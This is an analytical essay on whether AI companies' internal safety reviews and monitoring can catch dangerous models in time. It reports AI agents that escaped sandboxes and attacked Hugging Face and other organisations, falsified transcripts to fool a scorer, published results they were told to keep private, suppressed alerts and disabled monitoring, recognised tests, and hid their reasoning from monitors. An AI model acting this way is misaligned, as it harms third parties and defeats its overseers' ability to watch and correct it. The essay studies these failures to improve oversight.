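Companies sometimes lost a lot of ground when they held models back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI also lost ground after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it would have found a reason to release if it had cared only about its rank. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook the older GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability at a lower price. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index when it came out, ahead of Gemini's 60 but behind Fable's 65.

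Investors seem to have resisted less than Karpf's argument would lead one to expect. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the announcement caused. But the six-week delay evidently didn't alarm shareholders. They might react differently to a year's delay, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

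The last column of the table supports the critics. Anthropic delayed a training run while continuing to sell new models, and OpenAI replaced a cancelled model within two months. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, so the smaller model of the cancelled generation went on sale. Releasing it may have been reasonable, because a smaller model can pass a test that a larger one fails. Still, OpenAI lost one product only briefly and kept the rest of its business going.

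A company can also keep using a model internally while it delays the public release. Of the delays in the table, only those that stopped training or tool use reduced what the models could do inside the company.

### Whether reviews or incidents caused the delays

A delay supports the case for internal review only if the review caused it. If managers stop a model because an accident has become public, they are reacting to embarrassment, too late to prevent the accident.

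Six of the seven delays dated in the table came after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The period after the announcement covers about 40% of the year up to November 30. If delays were independent and equally likely on any day, the chance that at least six of seven would fall in that period would be about 2%. Muse might be a second delay that began before the announcement. If its delay lasted at least three months and had ended by the time Zuckerberg wrote about it in mid-September, it began by mid-June. Including it raises the chance to about 5%.

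This makes it likely that something changed in the summer, but public embarrassment is only one explanation. Models were also becoming more capable, so a good review would stop more of them. Companies may have become more willing to announce delays they once kept quiet. The delays were not independent, since OpenAI's decisions in late September were only days apart.

Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of Mythos is the clearest case of a company acting on its own test results. Anthropic made the decision months before the Hugging Face attack and cited a skill that evaluators had measured. It might also have had commercial reasons, such as publicity or a shortage of computing power. If dated records show that evaluators recommended restrictions before anyone discussed marketing or server capacity, the review was probably the deciding factor.

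Outsiders can partly separate the two causes of OpenAI's August pauses. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI denied acting solely because of the breach, and that many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were on hold until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so Astra's test results alone could have justified that hold. The two-week halt in training is harder to attribute to a review. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* presents it as a response to the July attack, which a different model had mostly carried out.

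An accident at OpenAI seems to have prompted Anthropic's review. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In a post at the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments. The break-ins dated back to April. Staff found them once they looked, so they had been able to detect them but had lacked a reason to search.

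OpenAI's own monitoring detected the incident that led to its September pause. But the company was also disclosing that its agents had probed government websites during the summer, and pausing then helped it show that it was taking the matter seriously. By mid-November it had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Such a specific repair is what one would expect if OpenAI was trying to fix a fault and not just waiting for the news to fade.

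The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like the result of a release review. KBC quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about the work it had done. These findings concern one model, and OpenAI could have reached them without any public scandal. But the decision came within days of the training pause, when a release would have attracted unusual scrutiny.

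Comparing GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 would settle much of this. If GPT-6 Astra had exceeded its authority in, say, 0.5% of test tasks and GPT-6.1 in 1%, a review using the same standard for both would have caught a worse model. If GPT-6.1 had scored 0.4%, OpenAI must have raised its standard between the two decisions, and the summer's incidents would be the obvious reason. The cancellation led to a safer product if GPT-6.2 passed the test that GPT-6.1 had failed, at the same standard, but it only postponed the risk if OpenAI lowered the standard.

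Anthropic says no incident caused its pretraining delay, and its statement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), rules out even "a credible concern" that one had occurred. The company's share prospectus of October 26 stated that it had recently postponed the work by more than a month to protect the model's weights. Tech Trenches accepts the prospectus as evidence that something changed, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. Amodei has said he may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). If Anthropic wrote down in November what counts as "satisfactory", an embedded evaluator could check whether the company kept to it.

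In a post that ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta delayed Muse "as part of our day-to-day work", without calling on anyone else to do the same. If the delay was routine, it is evidence that internal review can work quietly. But he gave no dates or test results, and the announcement came three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. KTVU also reports that on August 5 Meta disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a badly configured security test. That incident can't explain the delay if the delay started first.

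Public stops also give a biased picture of how often reviews succeed. If a team persuades engineers to fix a fault early, it may never need to block the release, and the company announces nothing. The company may also announce nothing when managers overrule the team. To judge a review, an outsider would need to know everything it examined, what it recommended and what management did. Reviewers who got management to delay eight models have real influence, even without a veto, if they objected to ten, but little if they objected to 100.

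### Dissolved teams and withdrawn promises

OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams makes it harder to trust that reviewers can keep their influence. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI.

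Neither team ran release reviews, so dissolving them didn't directly remove a check on any particular model. But it did show that a promise of resources to safety staff could lapse within a year, and staff who rely on such a promise can't enforce it.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks for releases. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Separate senior staff in existing teams took over biological and cyber risks, and apparently nobody lost their job.

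An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders for each kind of risk all report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that OpenAI had assigned these risks to different senior staff, so they mostly disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

Constantin objects that no single team now assesses a model's risks as a whole. Two specialists might each approve a model that is only moderately good at hacking and at AI research, even though it can combine the two to break into a research cluster and train a copy of itself. But the specialists all report to Jain, who can put their findings together. Two months after the reported break-up, she was the executive who explained why OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The new structure evidently didn't prevent the company's most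 drastic release decision of the year.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers get from months to days in some cases. Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Whether he was right depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a flaw, and are equally likely to find it on any day. A team with six months has a more than 99% chance of finding it, and a team with one week has about a 21% chance. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the one-week team's chance rises to about 90%. But automation doesn't speed up the search this way for a flaw that only a human expert would think to look for.

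Anthropic's safety framework shows how a company can weaken a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models by danger into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next level required. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because the model might help novices build biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's policy at the time set general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests the original promise required.

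Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It published the new versions and a marked-up copy of the changes, although its main list of revisions didn't explicitly mention this one. The lapse was fairly mild, since Anthropic did apply the ASL-3 protections to the model it released. It dropped part of the preparation for a more dangerous model.

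The February 2026 change was more serious. Anthropic had pledged in its original framework to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have the lead required for a pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, since every company in a close race can give the same reason for not stopping.

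Anthropic has since delayed pretraining without waiting for its rivals, so dropping the pledge didn't prevent it from slowing down. But without the pledge, safety staff can no longer point to a rule that requires management to stop. They have to persuade management each time, in competition with everyone in the company who has a reason to continue.

### What gives nuclear staff the power to stop

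American nuclear power plants show what internal safety staff can do when the law supports them. Control-room operators work for the plant's owner, but each holds a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. They can shut down the reactor without asking a manager if they think safety is at risk. An operator who breaks the rules to please a manager can lose the licence, and with it the right to do the job anywhere in the country.

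A nuclear plant's operating licence also sets limits that the company didn't choose alone. It lists conditions that must hold while the reactor runs, and if one isn't met, the company must shut the reactor down or take a permitted remedy. For example, a typical licence gives a plant 72 hours to repair a broken emergency generator and, if the repair isn't finished, six more hours to stop producing power. The company needs the regulator's approval to change these conditions, whereas an AI company can rewrite its safety framework by itself.

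Federal rules also require that staff who check the quality of equipment and work have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. Another rule forbids employers to punish workers who raise safety concerns. The regulator's inspectors work at each plant, so if a manager overrules a warning, employees can talk to someone on site who has legal powers.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators cooperated because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. He also thought this worked partly because the regulator could punish companies that ignored their peers. This history fits quite well with Karpf's claim that monitoring fails without government enforcement, but it also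 suggests that voluntary inspection can be valuable once that enforcement exists.

Nuclear safety still fails at times, and commercial pressure can influence regulators too. In autumn 2001 the regulator drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for inspection, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had waited largely to limit the owner's costs.

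Much of this could apply to AI companies. A law could give the head of a release review a personal licence, protect that person from dismissal, and require a regulator's consent before a company loosens a threshold. But two differences limit the comparison. Engineers know fairly well what happens if a reactor loses its cooling, so a broken pump is a clear reason to stop, whereas reviewers of a model often argue over what a test result means. Also, a reactor that stops for a month loses a month's revenue, while an AI company that stops may find that its product is out of date. Its staff have to worry, as nuclear staff don't, that a more reckless competitor will overtake them during the pause.

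### Making companies pay for harm

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most frontier models run on, thinks the law already gives companies enough reason to stop. In an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he said that if AI companies truly had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He said the damage to humanity would be too great and the companies could face civil and criminal liability. He added, "We have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." He rejected the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, because an executive who believes a product is unsafe can decline to launch it.

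Huang doesn't believe the companies are unable to contain their models, and he called the current debate a distraction. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one. He supports outside auditors, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). He has also said he would stop supplying a customer who was building unsafe AI, though *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) notes that he set limits on this and that his remedy is to speed up. Critics quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Закони не потрібні* point out that Nvidia profits from the AI boom and would lose sales if new rules slowed it. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and Karpf, who doesn't sell chips, cites a similar one. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has said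 the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable under existing law.

Liability has an advantage over a safety framework because the company can't rewrite it. Zuckerberg lists liability among companies' reasons to prevent harm. It can also strengthen a safety team. If an evaluator warns in writing that a model will break into other companies' systems, and managers release it anyway, a victim's lawyer can show the warning to a jury. Managers who know this will take warnings more seriously. But they may also ask evaluators to put less in writing, so liability works better where the law requires companies to keep records.

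Let a delay cost the company C and reduce the chance of an accident by p. The accident would do damage D, a court would make the company pay with probability q, and the company could pay at most W. Ignoring other costs, the company gains from the delay only if:

p × q × min(D, W) > C

Suppose a delay costs a company $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $200 billion accident by two percentage points. The delay is worth its cost because it prevents $4 billion of expected damage. But if victims have only a 50% chance of winning in court, the delay saves the company just $2 billion, so the company is better off financially releasing the model without it. Victims may well struggle to win, because the logs of what an agent did are on the company's servers.

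The limit W matters most for the worst accidents. Suppose the damage would be $5 trillion, the company could pay $1 trillion, and the delay cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The delay prevents $10 billion of expected damage, but saves the company only $2 billion even if it is certain to lose in court. If people lost control of AI irreversibly, there might be no working court to award damages. Lawmakers can reduce this gap by making companies buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards before an accident. The nuclear industry has compulsory insurance, but Congress also capped its total liability and relies on licences and inspectors to prevent accidents.

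Lawsuits can also discourage companies from delaying models. Tom's Hardware reports that AI companies which agreed to slow development now face an antitrust suit in which the plaintiffs call their plans "self-serving". A chief executive advised to delay a model together with a rival therefore has to consider being sued for the delay as well as for the release. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may show more clearly what a release can cost. If the state wins substantial damages for an accident during testing, safety staff will have a figure to show managers who want to skip a review.

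## Can reviewers see the danger in time?

Licences, lawsuits and vetoes help only if somebody notices the danger. OpenAI's staff could at any time have stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but they didn't begin to stop them until July 19, 2026, six days after the attack had ended.

### The Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI

The tests belonged to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. To measure the model's full ability, OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. The company relied on sandboxes to keep the agents apart and off the internet.

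Agents had been getting around both restrictions since May, during training. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other messages on a shared internal service, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
| June 27 | Probed the research network | On-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
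| July 4–7 | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Security staff found that agents had taken control of the service, repaired it and let the tests resume |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 16–17 | Went on attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
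| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The alarm on June 27 worked, and the staff who answered it discovered that agents were using an improvised message board. They let the test continue, perhaps because signs of hacking during a hacking test can suggest that the test is going well. When the service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, though one group of colleagues had seen it in May and another in June. They repaired vulnerable software without realising that they also had a problem with their models.

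OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post the same day it wrote "should have", which is a stronger admission.

OpenAI also had a tool that would probably have caught the attack. It was already using chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out, on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents. Pachocki explained that the company did not use this monitoring on these tests because it had underestimated the model. That reasoning was circular, because OpenAI was running the tests to find out what the model could do, yet it relied on a guess about the model's abilities to decide how closely to watch them.

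Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. On July 20, OpenAI's staff discovered stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while dealing with its own break-in, which is how OpenAI learned who had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public a day later, but it had taken almost eight weeks from the first sightings in May to understand what had happened.

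### What the investigators concluded

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

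Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Within hours they found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so nothing they found could have raised their scores.

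OpenAI blamed its training as well as its security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI had been training the model to do what it later did to Hugging Face without anyone noticing.

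The outside investigators also found that agents sometimes falsify records that reviewers might rely on. At least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a falsified entry. All the falsifications they saw were small trials meant to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, so the investigators could still read it to see what the agents were trying to do.

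Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable study of the company's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the questions they had agreed to leave aside included how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own inquiry was. So the investigators explained why the agents attacked, but not why the June alert failed to stop the tests.

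A lawsuit by California's attorney general may show whether reviewers at OpenAI could have seen the danger in time. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

### Other dangers found late

OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. Anthropic disclosed Claude's three break-ins on July 30, about three months after they began, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

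IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state filed the complaint on November 16. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion late, it would need better monitoring, but if it found out promptly and stayed silent, it would need a stricter duty to report.

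Anthropic also missed a much simpler fault. It ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No model had hidden the fault, and someone could have found it by checking whether the filters were on. A company that can overlook this for most of a year will probably also overlook subtler faults.

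### Why a review before release comes too late

A release review would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model that did most of the damage. Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests, which a company has to run before its reviewers have results to discuss.

Ordinary internal use can cause harm too. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks that a limited number of employees had been using. It failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case, despite an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, the model hacked its way onto the internet and published them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The former OpenAI researcher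 Steven Adler compared such accidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

Transformer also describes a less visible danger. Internal models now write much of the code that researchers use to build and monitor the next generation. A misaligned model could alter a few numbers in an experiment or hide an inconvenient result, and reviewers would then judge its successor partly on corrupted evidence.

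The period of internal use can be long. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They add that laws in California and New York and the European code of practice all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. Such a plan is useful but can fail, as OpenAI's did for ExploitGym when the agents broke out of the sandbox it relied on.

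Even a careful test of the finished product can miss what a model does in the laboratory. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get than under research conditions. If a model did this in 20% of research runs, reviewers who tested only the customers' version could see it in fewer than 0.2% of runs. They would correctly conclude that the product was much safer, but would learn little about the danger to the company's own network.

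Withholding a model from the public doesn't end this danger, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged in November. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber incidents, and disclosed a powerful internal model it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. That is reasonable if, as the essay assumes, the model poses little risk of catastrophe. If reviewers doubt this, they have to restrict internal use as well as release, and OpenAI's new three-stage review at least gives them a chance to do so.

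### Models that recognise a test

Moving the review earlier helps only if the evidence is sound, and two kinds of evidence are getting weaker. One is how models behave in tests, because they now often detect that they are being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability by asking models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both models and people did better with transcripts of agents at work than with chats, which is unfortunate because agents are the greater worry.

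Models have become much more capable since then. OpenAI says they are getting better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to test something. The next generation may recognize a test that fooled the last one, so reviewers can't keep reusing even a good test.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the OpenAI study described earlier, models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings less in tests than in real use. OpenAI thinks this depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. A model that believes the testers want caution will look safer than it is, while one that believes they want a solution by any means may look less safe than it is. The ExploitGym agents, which constantly reasoned about the scorer, seem to be the second kind. A reviewer who knows only that a model recognised the test can't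 tell whether the result overstates or understates its safety.

### Reasoning that staff can no longer read

Written reasoning is the other kind of evidence that is weakening. In July it was very informative. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, and others that refused to take part because it was unethical. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. A future swarm that didn't write down its intentions would give less warning.

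Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful by teaching the model to write what its graders like. Axios quoted anonymous employees as saying that some unreleased models already hide their reasoning. Written reasoning can also become less useful without any deception, if the model does more of its thinking in internal calculations that never become words.

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra concerns this second possibility. When OpenAI announced the model in September, reports suggested that it used a technique called "recurrent depth". Rediff explains that the technique moves some reasoning into internal computations that produce no readable text, which lowers cost and improves performance but makes the model harder to monitor. Greenblatt called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". He warned that extending it could make chain-of-thought monitoring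 useless, and his own investigation of the July attack had relied heavily on such monitoring. Adler wrote that, if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Altman called Astra a significant step forward in both capabilities and alignment. He and Greenblatt could both be right, because a model may behave better on average and still be harder to read when it misbehaves. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's Brockman, like Pachocki, has said that monitoring of written reasoning may become less effective. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites an OpenAI research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

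How serious this is depends on how much a model can work out without writing. If it can plan only a few steps ahead that way, an attack that lasts for days will still leave traces, because the agents need notes to remember what they have done and messages to coordinate. But its notes may reveal very little if it can plan the whole attack without writing. Greenblatt asked OpenAI to publish more about Astra's design and to let outsiders assess its effect on monitoring. The outsiders could plant known misbehaviour in Astra and in an older model and compare how often the same monitor catches it.

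### The arithmetic of rare failures

Reviewers would struggle to spot rare failures even in an honest model that couldn't recognise tests. Suppose a model fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks, and evaluators run 3,000 tests. The chance that they see no serious failures is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. If employees and customers then give the model a million tasks, they should expect about 100 serious failures.

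The evaluators in this example did nothing wrong, but 3,000 clean runs give 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 tasks. They would also have to repeat the runs whenever further training noticeably changed the model.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model recognises most tests and fails a tenth as often in testing as in real use, the chance of 3,000 clean runs rises to about 97%, but the model still fails 100 times in the million real tasks.

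Evaluators can also benefit from the difference between tests and use by testing the conditions in which failures are most likely. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. If evaluators could raise the failure rate in the example 47-fold by choosing impossible tasks, they should expect about 14 failures in 3,000 runs, and would almost certainly see at least one. But they have to know which conditions to choose, and OpenAI worked out the importance of impossible tasks only after the attack.

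The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but in July they were not. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Agents might work through a million tasks without trouble for weeks and then fail several hundred times in an afternoon. Tests that run each agent alone would miss failures that spread between agents.

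### The case that reviewers can keep up

People who think reviewers can keep up with the models usually trust monitoring of internal use most, because it only requires someone to notice a failure before it does much damage, not to predict it. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

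This is encouraging, but before running the replay OpenAI had already studied the attack and used what it learned to improve its monitors. The September 20 incident is better evidence because nobody expected it and the system still flagged it within 15 minutes. But an alert doesn't help if the staff who receive it let the test continue, as they did on June 27. OpenAI has therefore given its staff clearer rules about who must respond and who may stop a run, and it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the work automatically.

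The monitor must also keep working when an agent tries to stop it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint, as reported by the Associated Press. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and reporting this. It also tested its monitors that month against simulated attempts to evade or disable them, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. But such simulations are only as good as the agents OpenAI uses as attackers, and the next model may be better at evading or disabling monitors.

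Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help if written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI already uses a simple form of it, according to Business Today, which describes a first layer of monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity before other models examine its reasoning and actions. These probes don't depend on what the model writes, so they might still work on a model like Astra. But a probe finds patterns it has been trained to recognise, and OpenAI's replay tested all the layers together, so it doesn't show how well the probes would work alone. Goodfire's agreement to study training runs inside OpenAI dates only from November 16, and it has yet to show whether deeper methods can find a problem nobody was looking for.

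Stronger tests have helped mainly with failures already seen. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. Anthropic argued in a November 13 paper that single prompts and counts of refusals may not show how a model behaves in practice, and Kumari reports that the company wants tests that follow a whole conversation. Such tests would catch a model that refuses at first and gives in later. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing certain biological requests, which shows that a good test can also find a new fault before release, at least where experts know which questions to ask.

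Automated alignment research has produced the least so far, though it may matter most if progress speeds up. AI agents already search for misbehaviour, attack sandboxes and help engineers secure OpenAI's systems. This work is useful for testing and security, but it doesn't show that an AI system can discover how to make a more capable successor trustworthy. People would also have to check the system's results. Reviewers can examine a flaw it reports, but if it reports finding none, they have to decide whether to believe it.
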